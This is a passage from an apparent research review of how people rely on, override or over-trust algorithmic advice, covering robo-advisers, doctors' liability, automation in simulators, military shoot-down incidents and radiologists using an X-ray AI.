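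Dietvorst suggests building models that suit users' preferences, since people may then use them more. This would be a bad choice where large errors cause most of the harm. A drug-dosing program that is usually perfect but occasionally off by a factor of ten would be worse than one that is always slightly off, even if doctors preferred the first.

A safer approach may be to tell people how uncertain a forecast is. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested advice with a confidence interval, such as "70, and probably between 60 and 80". In all but one of their studies, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it included an interval, although the increase was not always statistically significant. This is evidence against the common belief that advisers lose influence by admitting uncertainty.

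### Investors with conflicting advice

Investment is a natural place to look for effects of risk attitude. In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) asked 804 people interested in the stock market to imagine using a website where an algorithm recommended buying a share and a group of analysts recommended selling it, or the reverse. Participants rated how much they intended to follow each source, from 1 to 7.

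| | Less willing to take risks | More willing to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow the algorithm | 3.57 | 4.39 |
| Intention to follow the human experts | 3.28 | 4.17 |
| Difference in favour of the algorithm | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Judging by these averages, risk-takers were more willing to follow advice from both sources, but risk attitude had almost no effect on how strongly people preferred one source over the other.

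Participants who gave a high rating to one source tended to give a high rating to the other, with a correlation of 0.37, although one recommended buying a share and the other recommended selling it. The ratings may therefore reflect general enthusiasm for investing more than a choice between advisers. Participants also had no money at stake, and risk attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in each rating after statistical adjustment.

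The results also depended on whether people already liked algorithms. Among those who did, risk-takers were more willing than cautious people to follow the algorithm (4.98 compared with 4.24). Among those who disliked algorithms, risk-takers were less willing (2.74 compared with 3.09). Pal and colleagues suggest that cautious people who disliked algorithms still saw this one as a safety net. Alternatively, cautious people may have given more moderate ratings in general because they were unsure what to do.

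*Dowody eksperymentalne wpływu skłonności do podejmowania ryzyka na skłonność do stosowania robodoradców* ("Experimental evidence on the effect of risk propensity on the use of robo-advisers") reports a Polish experiment in which 105 business students received virtual money. They could invest it in Warsaw-listed securities by themselves, with a human adviser or with a *robo-adviser*, a program that makes investment decisions. Their returns added to or reduced their course points. The more risk-averse students invested less through the robo-adviser, while attitudes to AI made no difference.

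Cautious students would behave this way if they saw the robo-adviser as the least predictable choice. But the experiment didn't assign their risk attitudes, so something related to caution, such as inexperience with investing, might be the real cause. Pal and colleagues also found that attitudes to algorithms were by far the strongest predictor of willingness to follow one, whereas among these students they predicted nothing. Pal and colleagues measured both attitudes and willingness through similar statements on the same questionnaire, but the students put course points at risk, which is a stronger test.

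*Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (2022) tried to remove risk attitude from the decision to use a robo-adviser. 160 German students either chose share portfolios themselves or delegated the choice to a robo-adviser that always picked the best portfolio. The researchers divided each dividend by the portfolio's variance before paying it out, so that riskier portfolios paid less.

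In the first task, two shares each had an independent 50% chance of paying a dividend. Someone who bought one of each had a 25% chance of earning nothing, a 50% chance of €1.25 and a 25% chance of €2.50. Someone who bought two of the same share had a 50% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of €1.25. The mixed portfolio is better whatever a person's attitude to risk, and the robo-adviser would pick it. Even so, students delegated only about 40% of their decisions. They could have found the best portfolio themselves, so refusing help was not always a mistake, but on average it reduced their pay, and risk aversion cannot explain that loss.

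### Relying on a weak forecaster

Investors can also trust an algorithm too much. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a graph of the previous year. The students then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. They knew the algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% for half of them and 18.4% for the others. Some first made ten practice forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Their average error was about 8%, so the algorithm with the 4.9% error was better than they were and the other was much worse.

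| Weight of advice | Good algorithm (4.9% error) | Weak algorithm (18.4% error) |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Practice, with feedback on own forecasts | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Practice, with feedback on own and algorithm's forecasts | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students gave the two algorithms about the same weight. An error of 18.4% means little to someone who doesn't know how well people usually do. Students may have moved halfway towards the algorithm's forecast because it felt like a sensible hedge, but this usually adds error when the algorithm is a much worse forecaster.

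Practice helped a great deal, but using the weak algorithm still made students' forecasts worse. This is slightly surprising, because giving a poor forecast a small weight can improve accuracy. If the students' errors and the algorithm's were unrelated, the best weight would have been about 0.16, by a rough calculation from the two average errors, and the students used 0.17. Perhaps they and the algorithm made similar mistakes, such as extrapolating recent trends, or students moved furthest towards the algorithm's forecasts when those were most wrong.

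In a second task, students had to choose one of the two forecasts outright. They chose the good algorithm's forecast 62% of the time without practice, but only 48% of the time after practising and learning their own scores, even though these were worse than the algorithm's. Tse and colleagues think the students had expected to do even worse. Lee and Moray's theory would predict the same change, since practice raised the students' self-confidence.

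Tse and colleagues also measured risk aversion, and accounting for it did not change their main results. Risk aversion therefore doesn't explain why students gave the weak algorithm so much weight.

### Whether people prefer an algorithm like themselves

If people want advice that suits their own attitude to uncertainty, an adventurous person should prefer an adventurous algorithm. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game. Participants chose 70 times among ten boxes with different, unknown average payoffs. They could *exploit*, by returning to the box that had paid best so far, or *explore*, by trying one they knew less about.

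The 587 people in the analysis first played alone, which showed how much each of them liked to explore. Most then played again with recommendations from an algorithm, which gave each box a score and suggested the highest:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected payoff} + \varphi \times \text{uncertainty about that payoff}$$

The algorithm scores each box by multiplying its uncertainty by φ and adding the result to its expected payoff, then suggests the box with the higher score. If a familiar box has an expected payoff of 58 points with an uncertainty of 2, and an unfamiliar box has an expected payoff of 52 with an uncertainty of 5, a φ of 0.4 gives scores of 58.8 and 54, so the algorithm suggests the familiar box. A φ of 3.3 gives scores of 64.6 and 68.5, so it suggests the unfamiliar one. Bao and colleagues used these two values and a middle value of 1.4. In simulations, all three versions of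 the algorithm earned about the same.

People followed an algorithm most when it explored less than they did, not when it explored about as much. Their choices matched the recommendation an average of 57 times per game with the least exploratory version, 54 with the middle one and 35 with the most exploratory one.

A cautious algorithm mostly suggests boxes that people would have picked anyway, so counting how often their choices match its advice overstates its influence. Bao and colleagues therefore used each person's first games to predict what they would have done alone, and still found the same pattern. That correction is incomplete, because even people who never received advice switched boxes less in the later games (22 times per game, down from 32). Someone who switched less because of practice would therefore appear to have been influenced by the cautious algorithm. But practice doesn't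 explain why people also rated the most exploratory version as clearly less helpful.

The researchers suggest that people took consistent advice as a sign of expertise and thought changing advice looked random. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti, whose participants liked variable forecasters. The results may differ because people sometimes see a variable forecaster get an answer exactly right. Choosing a box has no exactly right answer, and the benefit of exploring comes later, when it is hard to credit to any one recommendation.

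Matching an adviser to the client's risk profile may work better for financial advice than in the box game. Bao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Capponi and others, in which clients were especially willing to follow a robo-adviser that adapted to their risk profile. An investor has good reason to want advice that reflects how much she can afford to lose, whereas everyone in the box game had the same goal of earning points.

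### Blame and legal liability

For a professional, the riskier option may be the one that is harder to defend afterwards. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after a decision about a drug dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in the same way.

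In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to act on AI warnings she doubts, and less reason to question an all-clear from the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge similarly feared losses from departing from a recommendation.

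Suppose a patient comes to harm whenever the doctor makes the wrong choice, and a harmed patient wins a claim 20% of the time if the doctor followed the AI and 40% of the time if she overrode it. If the AI has probability *p* of being wrong, her chance of losing a claim is 0.2*p* if she follows it and 0.4(1 − *p*) if she overrides it. A doctor who cared only about claims would override the AI only when *p* was above two-thirds. At *p* = 0.6, she would follow advice she thought was probably wrong. Her degree of risk aversion makes no difference, because both choices risk the same loss and differ only in how likely it is.

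These experiments measured how members of the public judge doctors, so they do not show how doctors respond to the prospect of being judged. Doctors may misjudge what jurors think, and most also care about their patients and their own standards.

The German robo-adviser experiment tested whether accountability changes behaviour, although with students and small sums. Half of the students chose portfolios for another participant, who could demand an explanation in person afterwards. They tried harder and chose better portfolios, but still delegated only about 40% of decisions. Any desire to use the robo-adviser to avoid blame, or to avoid using it for fear of blame, was too weak to detect.

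Concern for reputation can instead lead people to override algorithms. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model of a worker who sees an algorithm's forecast and also has information of his own. Able workers have better information, so they have good reason to override the algorithm more often. Following it therefore suggests a lack of ability, and workers override it even when their own information is worse. The model also predicts more overriding when the algorithm is more uncertain, as Dietvorst and Bharti found. Unlike their explanation, the reputational one requires somebody to be watching. Consistent with the reputational explanation, Almog's remote workers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

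A hospital doctor may worry about both her reputation and her legal liability. Colleagues can see every time she defers to the AI, while a court would examine her decision only if a patient came to harm. Reputation might therefore matter more in routine cases, and liability in cases where a mistake could be serious.

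## Situation awareness in simulators and accident investigations

Unlike the doctors and investors in the last section, who could study a case that didn't change, pilots, plant operators and air defence crews have to keep track of a changing situation while they judge recommendations about it.

### Three levels, and how to measure them

The American engineer Mica Endsley treats the three parts of situation awareness as levels. An air traffic controller might perceive that two aircraft are both at 37,000 feet (level 1), understand that their routes cross (level 2) and anticipate that they will come too close in four minutes (level 3). If she misreads an altitude at level 1, she will probably get the other two wrong.

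Endsley also developed the best-known measure of these levels, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions about each level, such as how high an aircraft is, which routes cross and which two aircraft will come too close to each other. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record.

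Questioning people about the situation with the screens off is better than asking how aware they feel, because people who have lost track of a situation often don't know it. But this method partly tests memory, so a controller who can't recall an altitude but knows where to find it would score badly and might still do her job well. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time the answers. Others infer poor awareness from people's mistakes, which is circular if they then use poor awareness to explain those mistakes.

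### How an aid leaves people out of the loop

Suppose an automated aid manages the air supply in a spacecraft. When it works well, the operator checks the readings less often. She last saw the nitrogen tank at 80%, and it has since fallen to 60%. The aid now reports a leaking valve. To judge that diagnosis, she needs to know whether the level dropped suddenly or gradually, but she didn't see it drop. She can accept the diagnosis or spend time working out the state of the system while the fault gets worse.

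Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide it into trouble noticing that a system has failed and trouble working out what state it is in. People can also lose track of what the automation is doing. The slides give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot was following an instruction they didn't realize they had given.

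Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested the idea with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They had seen the information (level 1) but understood its meaning less well (level 2).

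Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had switched from working things out to watching passively. That would explain why it fell less when people kept more control over the decisions. It also suggests that telling people to watch the screen more closely might not help much, since they were already taking in the basic facts.

### Looking without seeing

Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch examined this more closely in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2012), using the simulated life-support system from the night-session experiment. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three aids, and another 14 worked without one. Everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes at the start and again at the end. In between, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

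| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis and automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to identify a fault | 28.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
| Seconds with oxygen out of range | 143 | 138 | 103 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control at the end, compared with the start | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

The most automated aid helped most while it worked, but its users, unlike the others, did not get better at stabilising the system by hand. A similar problem appeared after the night sessions. These users' ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, perhaps because they had kept checking diagnoses.

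The degree of automation made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups of 14. Having an aid at all mattered much more, since only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to recognise the error. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as if they had noticed nothing unexpected.

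In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues froze the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had checked and what those readings showed. All 88 students used the most automated aid, and 11 followed its wrong diagnosis. Six of the 11 had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and only one knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall everything they had checked.

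This bears on Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias. From a computer log, five students would have appeared to look at the contrary evidence and defer to the machine, but judging by their answers to the questions, only one did. Because the freeze came after the students had decided, it's unclear exactly when the others went wrong. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may have read the number correctly and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision.

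The second experiment also tested the effect of an early error. Half the students were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and two of those 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would occur about 5% of the time if the early error made no difference. The students' checking is better evidence of an effect. Those who had met the early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92.0% for the others. After the early error, students' trust gradually recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking.

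Among students who had not met an early error, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The attentional account would predict an increase. These numbers are too small to show that a good record makes people safer, but there was no sign that it made the students more careless within two hours.

### Whether more automation means a harder fall

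Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by *degree of automation*, which rises as a machine takes over more of a task or later stages of it. In medicine, the stages might be to draw attention to a symptom, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment and give the drug.

A rank correlation was calculated for each experiment. It is +1 if the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it fell with every increase, and 0 if there was no trend.

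| | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine use but hurt after a breakdown. Wickens and his colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The figures describe the consistency of the trends, not their size, so an experiment in which people took one second longer to recover could count as much as one in which they took a minute longer.

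The researchers also treated every statistically non-significant difference as a tie, so they could have missed real effects in small experiments. Because they counted following wrong advice as one sign of poor situation awareness, their result for awareness partly measures over-reliance and can't show that poor awareness caused it.

Their most practical conclusion was that the danger rises sharply when a machine moves from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that line, but only two measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the reported correlation of −0.90 with that performance rests on those two. Both were by Manzey's group and used the life-support simulation, which makes the figure weak evidence for a general rule.

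After a breakdown, people know, or soon discover, that they must do the work themselves, whereas a wrong recommendation looks as good to a reviewer as any other. The life-support experiment suggests that an aid can worsen one problem without worsening the other, because the most automated aid weakened manual control without making its users noticeably easier to mislead.

### The objection from professional operators

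Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled people doing real jobs. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four showed almost no sign of the effect.

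That objection shows how little anyone knew about professionals, but it is weak evidence that they are immune. Only one of the four studies, an experiment with air traffic controllers, had measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. Their workload did not change, and neither did their performance when something failed.

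Wickens had helped to write the meta-analysis, and he and three colleagues replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant, not the computer support. An aid that is still working might well help a crew to deal with a stuck valve.
- The awareness test asked which measurements were important, not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
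- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.
- There may have been too few crews to detect a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine use and failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

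The first two objections seem the strongest. Endsley's technique would have tested what the crews understood about the plant during the procedure, whereas they could answer a question about importance from training alone. The objection about sample size is also fair, but many of the experiments in the meta-analysis were small too.

The crews' own reports conflict with the other results but are hard to dismiss. Skilled people may have noticed that they were losing track of the situation and worked harder to compensate, as Hockey's theory would predict. But the workload ratings did not rise, so there is no direct evidence of this extra effort.

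Other simulator studies add to the doubt but do not resolve it. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier procedure experiment in which automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone, and the slides describe them as licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another.

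In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and crews helped when systems failed. Experts reviewed 17 moments when a crew had probably been out of the loop, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. They also tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment by degree of automation, and found that different reasonable formulas could produce almost any order.

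That last difficulty may matter most to a designer. A laboratory aid can have three clearly distinct versions, but a power station has hundreds of automatic controllers, limits and safety devices that switch in and out. Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it may be hard to say which of two control rooms is more automated.

### Predicting who will take over well

If people's condition predicts how well they will take over from automation, a system could hand work back or take on more before trouble starts. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, using an air traffic control simulation with 204 students. For half of them, the automation found pairs of aircraft that would come too close and moved one of each pair to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the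 same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged which needed action.

Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts without warning. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10.

Students with the more automated version took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, as the lumberjack effect predicts. They did not miss significantly more of these conflicts themselves. They trusted the automation more but reported about the same fatigue.

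The researchers then compared the ratings before each failure with whether the student caught the missed conflict. Students were less likely to catch it when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more likely to catch it when their trust was above their own average. The table shows these effects as percentages for a hypothetical student who normally catches 80% of missed conflicts.

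| One-point rise above the student's own average | Conflicts caught |
|---|---|
| No change in any rating | 80% |
| Workload | 70% |
| Fatigue | 74% |
| Trust | 84% |

Students who were more tired than other students also caught fewer conflicts. Engagement did not predict performance when the researchers combined the two groups.

The result for trust seems odd if trust leads to complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the automation more had learned what it could and could not do. Alternatively, students who felt in control may have rated everything favourably, including the automation. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether trusting students had a better picture of the traffic.

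Griffiths and others got different results in an experiment published in 2022, which used the same more automated version and 102 students from the same university.

| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment, same type of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in trust | Slower to take over, especially among trusting students | No effect |
| Rise in fatigue | Faster to take over, among students with low fatigue | No effect |
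| Rise in workload | No effect | Fewer missed conflicts caught |
| Higher engagement than other students | Not measured | Faster to take over |

The later students did an extra hour of work before the main task and reported more fatigue and workload, which might explain some of the differences. Others might be due to chance. Testing four ratings between people, within people, and for the interaction of the two, with speed and accuracy tested separately, gives 24 chances to find an effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear even if none of the ratings mattered.

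The link between workload and missed conflicts appeared in both 2025 groups, so it is more likely to hold than the others. But the researchers did not assign students to feel overloaded, so the link may not be causal. Workload and fatigue also tended to rise together, and the researchers analysed them separately, so it is unclear which one mattered. A system that took control away from people whenever they reported feeling tired would rely on evidence that has so far differed between experiments.

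### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and was flying towards the ship.

The navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and sending an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings show that it was climbing and sending only a civilian code.

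The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator seems to have left the device that reads these codes aimed at the airport after the airliner had moved on. Once crew members believed they were tracking a fighter, they misreported its altitude. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. He called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew fitted the evidence to the attack they expected.

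Here a false conclusion seems to have affected how people read the numbers, whereas Endsley's levels suggest that a misread number leads to a false conclusion. Narrowed attention could have made this worse by leaving the crew with fewer cues that contradicted the idea of an attack.

Display design and a change of track number are plausible explanations as well as stress. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether it was rising or falling. Later analysts also noticed that the system had changed the airliner's track number and that the old number had gone to a US military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

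The captain also had reason to fear doing nothing, because Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In the earlier calculation about warnings, acting seems the better choice at a lower probability when missing a real threat would be very harmful, so a calm captain with the same false reports might also have fired.

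### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base. Both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot's software had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore thought they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

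The crew did check, but the battery's signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no answer. The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. In terms of the earlier calculation, the check had almost no chance of catching this error, however carefully the crew did it.

The board found problems beyond the crew. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board accepted that they had followed the rules for self-defence, but thought a more experienced crew might have waited.

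Accepting the classification was a commission error and a case of over-reliance, as defined here. Complacency is a much weaker fit, because the crew made a check and had little time for another. A US Defense Science Board task force later reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That much automation and trust suits an attack by many missiles at once, when people can't examine each one, but there was no such attack that night.

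| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot battery, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the system | Correct altitude and civilian code | Wrong classification as a missile |
| What the crew did with it | Misread or misreported it | Accepted it after a check that gave no answer |
| Time to decide | Less than four minutes | About one minute |
| Likely effect of trusting the system more | Better chance of recognising an airliner | No help |

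Trusting the machine more might have saved the airliner, but trusting it less might have saved the Tornado, so neither would work as a general rule. Both crews needed a quick way to check which information to believe.

### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

Inquiries work best when they have recordings. The Aegis data established what the system had measured and ruled out the idea that it had tracked a descending aircraft. Investigators can also find combinations that few experimenters would think to test, such as a failed transponder, a missing radio link and a broad software rule on the same night.

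Accident investigations provide weaker evidence about what people were thinking. Nobody measured the *Vincennes* crew's stress or asked them during the battle what they believed. The crew gave their accounts after learning that they had killed civilians, which could have changed both their memories and what they were willing to say. An investigator who infers stress from mistakes can't then use those mistakes as evidence that stress causes them. Fogarty was also investigating his own navy, which had an interest in who was blamed.

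An inquiry also usually lacks a comparison group. In 2019, Gawron documented 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and a later analysis attributed 58% of them to out-of-the-loop or situation awareness problems. This figure is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because it doesn't show how often crews on safe flights had the same problems.

Suppose investigators find that crews were overloaded in 80% of accidents. If crews were also overloaded on 80% of safe flights, overload would not be associated with accidents. If they were overloaded on only 20% of safe flights, the odds of an accident would be 16 times as high for an overloaded crew. Accident reports show how often crews were overloaded in accidents, but not how often they were overloaded on safe flights.

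The closest available comparison for the *Vincennes* is the frigate *Sides*, which was tracking the same airliner and whose captain decided that it was not a threat. But the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and had different equipment and a different captain, so stress is only one of several possible explanations for his better judgement. Researchers could separate these explanations by playing the recorded tracks to several crews in a simulator and having only half of the crews fight a battle at the same time.

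## Studies that compare people using the same interface

The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* reached opposite conclusions about the same airliner, but their ships and equipment also differed. In experiments, people respond differently even when they all get the same aid and the same kind of case. People easily underestimate how much of that difference is due to chance.

### Luck that looks like a trait

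Suppose an aid has no effect on radiologists' accuracy. Each radiologist reads 30 X-rays without it and another 30 with it, and has an 80% chance of reading any X-ray correctly. By chance alone, about one radiologist in five would score at least 10 percentage points higher with the aid, and another one in five would score at least 10 points lower.

If the apparent winners repeated the test, their average gain would be close to zero, so a hospital that bought the aid only for them would waste its money. People who get an extreme score partly through luck tend to get a more ordinary one next time, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

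Luck also creates a false link between skill and benefit. The measured benefit is a person's error without the aid minus their error with it. A bad day without the aid raises both a radiologist's unaided error and the measured benefit, so weak readers seem to gain the most. In the example, someone who made three more mistakes than average without the aid would typically appear to gain three correct readings from it.

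Longer tests make the measured gains more precise, but the improvement is slow. In the example, the measured gains have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. To cut that to 2 points, each radiologist would have to read 800 X-rays with the aid and 800 without. Fewer readings are needed if the same X-rays are used both times, because a hard X-ray then lowers both scores, but the radiologists may remember their first reading.

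Researchers can also measure skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, so that one unlucky reading cannot affect both. Another precaution is to move each person's score towards the group average, moving noisier scores further. If half the variation in measured gains is luck, the best estimate for someone whose measured gain is 10 points above average is that her true gain is 5 points above.

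### One X-ray aid and 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) took both precautions. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. For half the readings, they also saw probabilities from an AI model called CheXpert. Of the radiologists, 107 read 60 cases once each, and the other 33 read 60 cases several times under different conditions, with two weeks between sessions. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer and measured how much closer each radiologist came to it with the AI.

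Averaged over the 15 findings, the effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. That range is narrow partly because many findings were rare and easy for radiologists to rule out. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Yu and colleagues tested whether radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit from AI assistance. A hospital would probably know all three about its own radiologists. The analysis used the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey.

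| How the researchers divided the radiologists | Fall in error, lower group | Fall in error, upper group |
|---|---|---|
| By each radiologist's measured benefit | −0.36 | 0.47 |
| By the benefit that experience, specialty and earlier AI use predicted | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A perfect predictor would have separated the groups by 0.83 points. The three facts together did not separate them at all, and none did so reliably alone. The result is too imprecise to rule out a modest link, because the confidence interval for each of the two predicted groups runs from about −0.2 to 0.4.

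Unaided skill was no better a predictor of how much radiologists benefited from the AI. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.31 points of apparent extra benefit, a highly significant link. The link was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Radiologists who were better without the AI were also generally better with it.

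Whether the AI was right about the case mattered far more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' answer, and rose by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. The second figure comes from only 371 judgements, compared with 176,130 for the first, but AI errors of 20 to 80 points also increased radiologists' error, and larger ones increased it more. Most of the radiologists read different random selections of cases, so some would have seen more of the AI's mistakes than others, which may explain part of the apparent difference between people.

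### How radiologists weigh the AI against themselves

The data came from a larger experiment with 227 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), so the two papers are not independent evidence. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not use, did improve it.

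Agarwal and colleagues explained this by estimating how much weight radiologists gave to each source. They worked in odds, so that a 20% probability is odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its output would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. The model that fitted best was roughly

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{strength of AI evidence})^{0.26} \times (\text{own odds})^{0.88}$$

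A radiologist who combined two independent sources perfectly would have 1 for both exponents. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% probability, and the AI's output is 16 times more likely if the finding is present than if it is absent. Combining the two perfectly would raise her estimate to 80% (odds of 4 to 1), but under the fitted formula it rises to only 38%.

But the AI's evidence usually isn't independent of hers, because both come from the same X-ray. If both judgements are based on the same faint shadow, the AI's output adds little to what she already knows, and she should stay near 20% rather than go up to 38%. Radiologists in the experiment seemed to ignore this overlap, which would explain why the AI's predictions made them less accurate when those predictions were uncertain.

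The same person can give an aid too little weight in one case and too much in another, so it is hard to classify people as trusting or sceptical. The estimated weight given to the AI also varied between radiologists. The AI improved average accuracy for 48% of them, but this is not evidence that they differed, because about half would appear to improve by chance if the AI had no effect.

### Skill and experience

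Other medical studies have conflicting results on who gains most. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists read scans first without an AI assistant and later with it. Those with little experience improved most. But the total number of correct answers rose from 181 to 188 out of 240, which was not statistically significant, and seven additional correct answers are too few to divide by experience. The meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

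How well people do with an aid is different from how much the aid helps them. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled studies of fracture reading and found that junior doctors using AI did worse than senior doctors using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. Junior doctors presumably do worse without AI too, so this does not mean that AI helps them less.

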